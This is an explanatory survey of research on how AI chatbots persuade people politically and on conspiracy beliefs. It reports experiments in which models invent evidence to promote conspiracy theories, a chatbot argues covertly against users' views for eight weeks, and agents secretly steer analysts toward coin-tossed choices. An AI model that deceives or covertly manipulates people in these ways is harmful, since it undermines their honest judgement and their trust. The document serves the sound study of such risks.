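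Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false ones. This held in all three countries and across different models, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to be truthful. Both an AI system and human coders from a politically balanced sample checked claims, so a biased fact-checker is a less likely explanation. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have more true and useful information for one side than for the other.

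### What the referees disputed

The published reviews of the voter study raise other problems. A shift of two points may mean that a committed supporter went from 100 to 98, which wouldn't change their vote. The researchers asked people how they intended to vote but did not check whether anyone voted or donated. The chatbots were also polite and used facts partly because they were instructed to, so finding these qualities in successful chatbots doesn't show that the chatbots discovered the best way to persuade.

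The longest dispute was about the number of statistical tests. One referee counted more than 40 analyses and asked for a correction, because with that many tests, some will look significant by chance. For example, the difference between talking about policy and personality had a p-value of 0.038 in one analysis and would not be significant after a correction. The referee also argued that corrected effects would be similar in size to those of human campaigns, but a correction doesn't change the estimated size of an effect, only how confident researchers can be in it. The objection therefore weakens the secondary findings more than the main one. After further revisions, the referee had no remaining concerns.

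### Seven newer models and the information prompt

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about raising the US minimum wage and about in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. In the first experiment, the chatbots increased the share of people supporting the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate. This is a better comparison than one with advertising effects from other studies, though the chatbots had far more time than the video to make their case. A technical fault stopped the minimum-wage video from playing, so the minimum-wage comparison relies on an earlier experiment.

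Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok was generally the least. But the information prompt, which Chen, Kalla and Le copied exactly from the 19-model study, had no overall advantage. These are the results for the four models in the second experiment:

| Model | Effect with a plain prompt | Effect with the information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
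| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the margins of error. GPT-5's drop is more convincing, because GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt in the first experiment, at 12.7 pp instead of 17.1. A prompt that works well for one generation of models can evidently make another less persuasive. Someone looking for the most persuasive chatbot would have to test each new model, and safety researchers who test only one prompt could underestimate the risk.

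Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations on ten strategies to see what the successful chatbots were doing. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Urging people to take a specific action, such as calling their state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this most often with the plain prompt. But a chatbot may be more likely to suggest calling a representative once the person already seems to agree, so this doesn't show that calls to action change minds.

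### From opinions to action

A cause needs people to do things for it, and the best way to change opinions may not be the best way to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments on this, using real petitions on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were more likely to sign. They also put slightly more work into a tedious clicking task, making 2.3 more clicks on average, and were 11.3 pp more likely to keep a donation with the organization behind the petition when they could switch it elsewhere.

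These effects were uncorrelated with the shifts in attitude, and information-heavy conversations did less to get people to act. A recruiter might therefore do better to explain what one more signature or donation would accomplish than to add more arguments for the cause.

A reward model trained on changes in opinion picks replies that change opinions, which may be the wrong replies for recruitment. Someone building a chatbot to recruit people would need to train it on what people did after each conversation. Organizations that collect signatures or donations online already record some of this data, and it may be easier to gather than survey answers.

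The gap also makes it hard to count converts. Some people will come to agree with a cause but never act on it. Others may sign a petition because a friendly chatbot asked them to, without changing their minds, so a movement that recruited through chatbots could collect many signatures but gain few believers. The actions in these experiments also took only seconds or minutes, while an organization that depends on its members needs them to keep taking part.

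## Talking people out of conspiracy theories and into them

Policy opinions are a weak test of whether a machine could instil a belief system, because changing one of them rarely changes the others. Conspiracy theories are a better test. A conspiracy theory claims that people secretly worked together to cause something of public importance, so it contradicts the accepted account. A few have turned out to be true, but many popular ones, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, conflict with a great deal of evidence.

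People who believe one conspiracy theory often believe others. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans about 15 well-known theories, and the highest-scoring tenth endorsed nearly all of them. Hardly anyone would do so if the beliefs were unrelated, so there is what Converse called constraint between them.

Conspiracy theories can explain away contrary evidence. Missing documents can show how thorough the cover-up was, and an expert who denies the theory may be part of the cover-up. Psychologists call such explanations self-sealing. Many also think that conspiracy beliefs meet a need for control, certainty or a sense of being unique, and that people defend these beliefs to protect their identity and their place in a group. On that view, facts should have almost no effect on believers.

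A conspiracy theory is only part of a belief system. It usually explains what happened, but not how people should live or organize society.

### The 2024 debunking experiments

Debunking can modestly reduce conspiracy beliefs, according to a meta-analysis reported in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026). Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that most corrections were too generic. Committed believers often know more details than the people arguing with them, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons.

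In the first experiment, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a single statement, and participants rated their statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the believers to three rounds of conversation with the model, which received each person's reasons and instructions to argue against those reasons. The other believers talked to it about a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted about eight minutes on average.

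Belief in the chosen theory fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the control group. After the conversation, 27% of the first group rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In a second experiment with a slightly different procedure, the effect was 12.3 points. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false.

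The effect lasted much longer than the effects on policy opinions. When the researchers surveyed participants again after ten days and after two months, they found no significant fading, whereas GPT-4o's effect on British political opinions shrank by more than half within a month. One possible reason is that a policy opinion draws on many considerations that people keep encountering in everyday life, while a believer who learns why a piece of evidence is wrong permanently loses that evidence. No experiment has tested this explanation.

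Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell. Among people who argued with the AI, belief in the theory they discussed dropped by 21%, and average belief in the 15 well-known theories dropped by about 8%. Coppock and Green found almost no such spillover when people read persuasive articles about policy. The difference may come more from the beliefs than from the chatbot. Many conspiracy theories share a premise, such as distrust of official accounts, and a person who doubts the premise has less reason to accept any of them. Participants may also have picked up a habit of looking for ordinary explanations.

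The effect was smaller for beliefs that mattered more to people. It was 5.8 points among those who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. Still, the effect extended beyond casual beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that similar conversations reduced belief in theories with centuries-old ties to religion and ethnicity.

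These figures from the 2024 experiments come from the original analysis, which contained errors. *Science* published a warning about the paper, which Phelan summarizes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected the public dataset, *Data from* (2024), in September 2026. Its main analyses include 2,044 believers and still show a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

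### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 experiments showed that the conversations worked but not why. People might have trusted the AI as a neutral authority, enjoyed having a patient listener, or been overwhelmed by the amount of text. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by removing one possible cause at a time. Its first experiment had 1,290 participants, whose belief averaged 82 out of 100 at the start.

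| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the original. Without facts, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. The 3.8-point drop in belief may overstate this version's effect, because this experiment had no control group, and belief fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group.

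The other versions may differ from the original by more than the table suggests, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or larger, which is more than half of the original effect. It rules out that any one of these features produced most of the effect, but a friendly tone or a neutral image could still add a little.

The short replies also help test whether AI persuades by making many claims, since they contained 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. In the tests on 19 models, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point larger effect, so eight or nine fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, the short version did 2.7 points better, with plausible values ranging from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. This suggests that when a chatbot knows a person's reasons, having the right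 counterargument matters more than the number of claims it makes. Political conversations may work differently, since they rarely depend on one piece of evidence.

In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 participants, the full conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points. A single message written for the individual had about 79% of that effect. People didn't need to defer to AI to be persuaded. Those who trusted it more changed their minds more, but belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with low trust. In a separate experiment, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* found that the arguments also worked when participants thought a person had written them.

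The version without facts removed evidence, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Lin and colleagues' fact-free chatbots in Canada and Poland had a similar problem. But the experiment's result is hard to reconcile with the view that believers are indifferent to evidence.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

If people respond to what looks like evidence, a chatbot could also use invented evidence to convince them of something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned each person an AI that argued for or against the theory, so they could compare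 persuasion in both directions from the same starting point.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third also used the standard version, but with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safety settings. The instructions in the first, second and fourth experiments allowed the AI to make up evidence. An AI system with web access rated the claims that supported the persuading AI's side.

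| Model | Change when promoting | Change when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Its safeguards also made little difference, because the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude raised belief the most and made the fewest false claims. This fits the earlier finding that false claims persuade no better than true ones, though the models differ in many other ways.

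These experiments had no control group. The researchers relied instead on earlier studies, in which people who discussed an unrelated topic barely changed their ratings. Those people were mostly firm believers, and uncertain people's answers may drift more. But drift would affect both groups in these experiments alike, so it could not explain the gap of about 25 points between them.

Debunking produced very large changes more often than promotion did. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs. Part of the gap may come from the scale. Participants started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but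 cannot rise by 40.

In the first experiment, participants also rated the arguments of the AI that promoted their theory as stronger and more informative than the debunker's. They found the promoting AI less adversarial and came away trusting AI slightly more. It was agreeing with something they already found half plausible. Promotion also increased belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

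### Undoing the change

After each deceptive conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then went through the transcript with them and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points more sceptical than they were at the start.

One participant was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails", supposed chemicals in aircraft trails, to control people's behaviour. Standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence in the claim rose from 49 to 99. During the conversation the participant wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power". After the correction, confidence fell to 10.

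Few people moved that far, but the case shows how quickly someone can gain and lose a belief that nothing else supports. The conditions for correction were also unusually favourable, because it came within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had just read, and began with an admission of possible deception. Outside an experiment, the person would have to come across a correction and believe it over the original source. For ethical reasons, the researchers could not leave any participants uncorrected, so there is no two-month result for promotion to compare with the one for debunking.

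### The accuracy instruction and the model that refused

Telling GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments reduced the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as strong as before. Some of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the AI failed to promote the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

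When the AI did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could still pick out suspicious facts, leave out their context, or combine true statements to imply something false. Psychologists call this paltering. It is an extreme form of the one-sided selection of any chatbot arguing a case, and checking claims one by one won't catch it.

Greater accuracy may not be the only reason the instruction worked. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's promotional conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as across all its promotional conversations. In the most accurate quarter under the new instruction, it rose by 5.1. The instruction may have made the AI hedge or mention counterevidence, or the accurate conversations may have concerned theories with more truth to them. The two groups were also recruited separately, and the people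 who talked to the AI with the accuracy instruction were about 11 years younger on average, but the similar results for debunking make these differences a less likely explanation.

GPT-5.2 behaved much like the restricted GPT-4o, though it was given no special instruction to do so. When told to promote a theory, it tried in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in most of the others, and openly refused in 16% of cases. As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Claude, Gemini and Grok tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations, so this resistance was not a general feature of newer models. A company can release a capable model that largely resists such requests, but someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can choose another model.

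### Believing a theory and posting about it

A belief system also needs people to pass it on. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote one imaginary social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they would be to share each one publicly. Five AI models then scored how strongly each post supported the theory.

Debunking lowered the share of people willing to post in support of their theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22.2 points. Promotion had much less effect. Willingness to post in support rose by 8.8 points after talking to Claude, 8.5 after Grok and about 4 after Gemini. None of these increases was statistically significant, although the same conversations raised private belief by 16 to 23 points.

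Costello and colleagues report that when the models followed their instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did. The ratio was 28 in the full sample, but that figure is a misleading guide to what a model that complies could do, because GPT-5.2's refusals cancelled out most of the other models' effect.

The most likely explanation is reputation. Earlier research has found that most people don't want to share false claims and that sharing them damages their standing with others. Someone whose confidence has risen from 55 to 75 may find a theory quite plausible but still not want to defend it in public. Someone who has just learned why the theory is wrong risks less by saying so. Debunking even reduced willingness to share among people whose private belief had not fallen, which suggests that they had become more cautious.

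But for support to fall by 24 points, at least 24% of these uncertain people must have been willing to post in favour of their theory before they talked to the AI. People evidently pass on theories they only half believe, and an AI that strengthens their belief does not necessarily make them post more. To spread a belief, a chatbot might have to change what people think their friends will tolerate, as well as what they privately believe.

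An imagined public post is also only one way to pass on a belief. Someone might tell a spouse, or join a forum where supporting the theory earns approval and doubting it could hurt a person's reputation instead. The experiment measured what people say they would tell a general audience, so it may understate how far an implanted belief would spread among people already inclined to accept it.

### From one theory to an ideology

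The promotion experiments come closer to implanting a belief than the policy experiments do, but they started with people who were already open to it. Every participant in the four experiments had chosen a theory and rated it as neither clearly true nor clearly false, so none of the experiments tested whether AI can convert a firm sceptic or strengthen a committed believer. Many of the theories were decades old, and the AI could draw on arguments that human believers had spent years developing. A new ideology would have no such stock of arguments, although a model that invented most of its evidence might not need one.

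Adopting an ideology also means accepting values and seeing many issues in the same way. The chemtrails participant's remark about standing up to people in power suggests how an explanation of events can lead to a political conclusion. But that is one sentence from one person, and the researchers measured belief in factual claims, not political commitments. The increased belief in other conspiracy theories is better evidence of a wider change. GPT-4o corrected the claims soon afterwards, so it is unclear whether that change would have become a settled outlook or disappeared.

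The participants did not join a group, which probably matters more. *Just the Facts* asked believers whether their friends and family agreed with their theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the AI reduced belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group, compared with about 13 for participants overall. This difference may be chance, because a test of whether the effect shrank steadily as agreement rose found no clear relationship. The participants also answered alone at a screen. The effect in the 2024 study was still there two months later, but that study's participants had not said how many people around them shared the belief.

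People who have absorbed a belief system usually have others to answer their doubts and a reason to distrust critics. Participants in the promotion experiments had only a few minutes of argument from a chatbot before another chatbot corrected it. A more demanding test, though very hard to justify ethically, would have an AI promote a theory for weeks, warn people what opponents would say, and introduce them to fellow believers before anyone tried to correct them.

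The debunking results suggest that even established believers might waver if they talked to an AI that disagreed with them, but they would first have to agree to the conversation. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) examined data from a public website where anyone can test a conspiracy belief against the debunking chatbot. Of the visitors he analysed, 61% became less certain and 17% became more certain, though there was no control group and some visitors were probably joking. Among those who gave their politics, 68% leaned Democratic, and more visitors held a doctorate than had stopped at high school. Dollman describes the visitors as the population least associated with conspiratorial thinking.

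## A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers recruited people for a conversation and chose the topic. Outside an experiment, people choose what to ask a chatbot, and few ask it to change their politics. Whoever controls a popular assistant could still slip arguments into its ordinary answers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested how much such arguments would change users' views.

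Kalla registered the plan in advance and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, this chatbot argued against the person's existing view without disclosing its instructions to do so. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

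The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the covert arguments would move an average person to the 51st percentile of the comparison group, and the open conversation would move them to the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert arguments and 21 for the open conversation.

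An effect as small as 0.034 is hard to tell from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, chance alone could easily make two of them differ by up to 0.09 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that margin. Even a true effect of 0.12, at the top of the range, would be a third as large as the open conversation's effect.

The design also favored the covert chatbot. It opposed whatever view each person held, so everyone could shift toward its position. A propagandist would push all users in the same direction and waste many arguments on people who already agreed.

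### Whether people met the arguments

Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it suggests two explanations for the small effect. The policy may rarely have come up, so few people encountered the arguments, or people may have encountered them often and remained unconvinced. The averages fit either explanation. If the covert arguments were as effective as the open conversation, only about 9% of the group would need to have encountered them (0.034 ÷ 0.36). If everyone encountered them, they were about a tenth as effective.

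Kalla concludes that experiments assigning people to openly persuasive conversations with chatbots probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into such conversations.

Data on what people discuss with chatbots also suggest that exposure was low. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited about 160 ChatGPT users in five American states with close Senate races, and had them ask ChatGPT what it could tell about them from past conversations. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that 41% of participants had discussed politics, elections or government with ChatGPT before the November election, and 50% after it. The analysis is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's description of each history. But if half the users in a contested state had never raised politics,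 far fewer than half would have raised one particular economic policy.

Covert persuasion can work well when people cannot avoid the question. Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, the analysts had to judge whether an advice programme had made a fictional cooperative's farms more productive. They made four technical decisions, such as how to measure productivity. Each had two defensible options. A coin toss determined which one the agent favoured, and nobody told the analysts.

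The analysts chose their agent's option 86% of the time. Because of the coin toss, they would have chosen it about half the time if the agent had no influence. Of those who already had a preference, 60% abandoned it when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when the agent agreed with them. Most analysts (77%) used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% openly said so.

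Anthropic's researchers had given the agents strong preferences, and choosing a statistical method is very different from holding a political conviction. The analysts also had to settle each question to finish the job, whereas Kalla's participants already had a view on the policy and could spend the eight weeks talking to the chatbot about other things. Still, the result makes it unlikely that covert arguments fail just because they are covert.

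Openness also doesn't explain why the single conversation did so much better. If anything, it should have made the chatbot less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 British policy stances on which chatbots had been especially persuasive. Before the chat, some participants saw a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions, which made it less persuasive. Costello and colleagues, however, found no detectable loss of persuasiveness when they gave conspiracy believers a similar warning.

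The open conversation probably benefited from coming at the end. Arguments from the first week had almost two months to fade, and in earlier experiments roughly half the effect of a political conversation disappeared within about a month.

Less evidence exists on whether people accept slanted answers in everyday use. Rutgers University researchers analysed about 40 million messages from some 74,000 Americans over a year. According to Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, users objected to an answer in only 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for evidence in 0.22%. People who meet a slanted answer might therefore let it pass, but that doesn't mean they believe it. Many questions about law and government are also practical and leave users little to dispute. Low exposure is the likelier reason for Kalla's result, though weak acceptance could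 have contributed.

### Small slants in ordinary answers

An assistant can also influence its users without anyone intending it. Daniel Karell and other researchers at Yale had almost 2,000 people read summaries of historical events, such as strikes and student protests, from either an AI or Wikipedia. According to Metro's *AI-chatbots sturen ongemerkt je mening, blijkt uit onderzoek* (2026), those who read the AI's summaries had slightly more liberal views afterward than those who read Wikipedia's. When the researchers deliberately gave the AI a conservative slant, readers' opinions shifted in that direction.

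Karell attributes the unintended effect to latent biases that a model picks up in training. The comparison with Wikipedia shows that the two sources had different effects, but it doesn't alone establish that Wikipedia was the neutral one. The deliberately conservative version helps here because it shows that a summary's slant can move opinion even when the reader only wanted to know what happened.

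The Yale researchers stress that the differences were small but suggest that they could build up in people who use AI often. Whether they do depends on how quickly each one fades. Suppose a person reads one slanted answer a week. If s is the shift from each answer and r is the share of any shift that survives from one week to the next, the total eventually levels off at:

ceiling = s ÷ (1 − r)

If opinion shifts by half a point each week and 90% of the accumulated shift survives to the next week, opinion would end up 5 points from where it began. If only half survives, it would end up 1 point away.

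The formula rests on two unlikely assumptions, that every answer pushes the same opinion and that the twentieth has as much effect as the first. Summaries of a strike and a student protest concern different events, and Coppock and Green found that persuading people on one subject barely moved their opinions on others. People also read and hear other things that week.

Small effects had eight weeks to accumulate in Kalla's trial, but they added up to very little. The trial only partly tests the Yale idea, because the covert chatbot argued about a single policy, while a slant acquired in training could affect answers on hundreds of subjects and would reach everyone who uses the model.

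Assistants that remember their users may not move everyone the same way. In the CITP audit, two AI judges rated the partisan slant of ChatGPT's answers with its memory of the user switched on and off. Before the election, memory shifted the answers towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. After the election, the shift was 0.08 and no longer statistically significant. The audit did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed. If the shift does affect opinions, it would strengthen views people already have, which is the opposite of what Kalla's chatbot attempted.

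### The price of a conversation

An organization that doesn't control a popular assistant has to pay for people's attention. Chen and colleagues compared that cost with the cost of ordinary campaigning. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the average effect on that person. For example, if each conversation costs $6.50 to obtain, and conversations persuade 13 people in 100, each persuaded voter costs $50.

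Once people had paid attention, the chatbots were no more persuasive than human messages. On a five-point scale, the tuition chatbot moved attitudes by 0.363 points and a three-minute video of a teacher moved them by 0.349. The difference was also negligible five weeks later. A second experiment compared a newer Claude model with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on college tuition, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of restrooms. The advertisements did slightly better on one measure and equally well on the other.

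The estimate that the chatbot costs at most $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video, assumes that the chatbot's effect would survive outside the experiment and that nearly all of the video's would not. Some difference is plausible, since a person who types replies must be reading, while a video can play to someone who has looked away. But at $74, the chatbot would lose its price advantage if it kept less than about three-quarters of its effect outside the experiment.

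The larger obstacle is getting enough people to talk to the chatbot. If people responded at the same rate as they did to the researchers' own advertisement, a campaign would have to show its offer to about 11 million people to get 100,000 conversations. Chen and colleagues concluded that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. Newer models are more persuasive, but that doesn't get more people to start a conversation.

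Simon bases his case against alarm on this difficulty. He thinks being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they have already formed is harder still. He also considers the laboratory effects modest, comparing a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

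### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further than Simon. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a technology that persuades better than human experts, its results should be visible by now, and he finds none. He thinks the experiments made persuasion unusually easy because participants had volunteered their attention, probably didn't hold their views strongly, and treated the AI as a trustworthy source.

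If the laboratory results carried over to a whole electorate, the effect would be easy to notice. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior researcher on the voter experiments, said that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched their stated vote after talking to a chatbot, as did about one in 25 in the United States. He added that stated intentions are not the same as votes. The effects might also cancel out if rival campaigns used equally good chatbots.

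Tadepalli starts with advertising in the 2026 American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 election cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Over 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advertisement showed a Michigan Democrat and his allies hiding in a Trojan horse. The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle suggested that such advertisements were often too absurd to work, and that true stories told by real people do better (NHPR, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

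This is weak evidence about persuasive chatbots. The campaigns used AI to make videos cheaply, and a video cannot answer a viewer's objections. Losing an election also doesn't show that an advertisement failed, because the candidate might have lost by more without it. NHPR relied on the judgements of strategists and voters, and nobody compared similar voters who had and had not seen the advertisements.

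A few campaigns used chatbots to hold conversations by text message, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 people, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one in Kalla's trial, the campaign would gain about 360 supporters, or fewer than four per thousand people contacted.

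Tadepalli finds the polls the most compelling evidence, because they underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI had persuaded voters late in the campaign, pollsters should have missed part of the swing, and Republicans should have beaten their polls because they bought most of the AI advertising.

But polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons, and an error that large would easily hide a half-point gain. Persuasion a month before the vote would have affected both the polls and the result, so it would have left no gap between them. The polls are therefore evidence against a large, late effect that favoured Republicans, but they provide little evidence about smaller or earlier effects.

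The most popular assistants also weren't pushing voters toward a candidate, as far as outsiders could tell. When participants in the CITP audit asked which candidate suited their priorities, ChatGPT explicitly recommended one in 2 of 576 answers before the election. A week after the election, when participants asked whom they should have voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to such questions cited Democracy Works, a non-profit source of official voting information, and afterwards none did. The researchers can't tell whether the date or the past tense of the questions made the difference. Because the assistants mostly avoided taking sides, the midterms can't show what a company could achieve by instructing its assistant to take one.

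### Influence operations and fabricated content

Foreign governments have fewer scruples than most campaigns, so covert influence operations might be a better place to look. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models. The report rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale for how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, meaning none caught on with a real audience. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

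The five operations are a dated and lopsided sample. OpenAI began these reports in 2024, when its models were much less capable, and it can only report the operations it catches, which may be the clumsiest. Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing for Nvidia's right to sell chips to China. He doubts the accounts changed anyone's mind, but this is his impression and he has no measurement of it.

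A broader collection of British cases gives a more mixed picture. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 pieces of false or misleading content that the fact-checking charity Full Fact investigated between January 2025 and March 2026. People in the UK had seen them tens of millions of times in total. The researchers judged that 46 had substantial potential to contribute to a specific harm, such as fraud, abuse or social unrest, and that the other 66 had little or none, in 24 cases because too few people believed them.

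Fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking, so the proportions may not hold for AI-generated content in general. They were certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases. Potential for harm is also an estimate of what could happen and doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. Still, the study shows why millions of views are a poor measure of influence, because much of the content reached a large audience that didn't believe it or had no reason to act on it.

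### People who choose the conversation

None of this evidence rules out small effects. A shift of half a percentage point could decide a close race and still be too small to detect in polls and election results. Campaigns also use AI in ways that leave no trace, such as drafting what volunteers say on doorsteps. Tadepalli sets aside AI systems that control what a social media platform recommends, which could influence people without arguing with them.

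Use of chatbots is growing too. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across the main assistants in March 2025, and they expected the risk to rise as more people used them. More users means more conversations in which a political subject comes up, but that would not help a covert persuader much if the subject remained as rare in each person's conversations as it seems to have been in Kalla's trial.

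A belief system needs reluctant listeners less than an election campaign does. A campaign must shift the average opinion of an electorate, most of whom don't want to talk about the election. A new religion or political movement can begin with very few people who choose to join. If one in a thousand of those 121 million daily users looked for a chatbot that taught a doctrine, it would have 121,000 willing listeners. Some people have already sought out a chatbot's teachings, as in Spiralism, a belief system that grew out of chatbot conversations. Kalla is right that chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation, but that doesn't protect people who want one.

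Eight weeks of argument about one economic policy is also very different from years of talking with a companion chatbot that a person trusts. Users would have told the companion about their worries, and it could raise a subject itself, whereas Kalla's chatbot had to wait for the user to do so. Most people seldom have a reason to mention an economic policy, while a belief system about how to live applies to work, illness, money and divorce. A chatbot that promoted one could therefore bring it up in many ordinary conversations. Each time it did, the user would also have another chance to notice what it was doing and stop trusting it.

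## How beliefs spread from person to person

People who adopt a doctrine while talking with a chatbot can pass it on to others who would never start such a conversation. How far it spreads depends partly on how many believers a person has to meet before adopting it. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call a contagion simple if one source is enough to pass it on, as with a cold or a football score, and complex if a person must first see several contacts adopt the belief or behaviour.

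Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might wait until more than one contact has adopted a belief or behavior before adopting it themselves. A strike or protest is more worthwhile when others take part. An unlikely story is more credible when several people tell it. A strange practice looks less deviant once friends have taken it up. Excitement builds when people gather.

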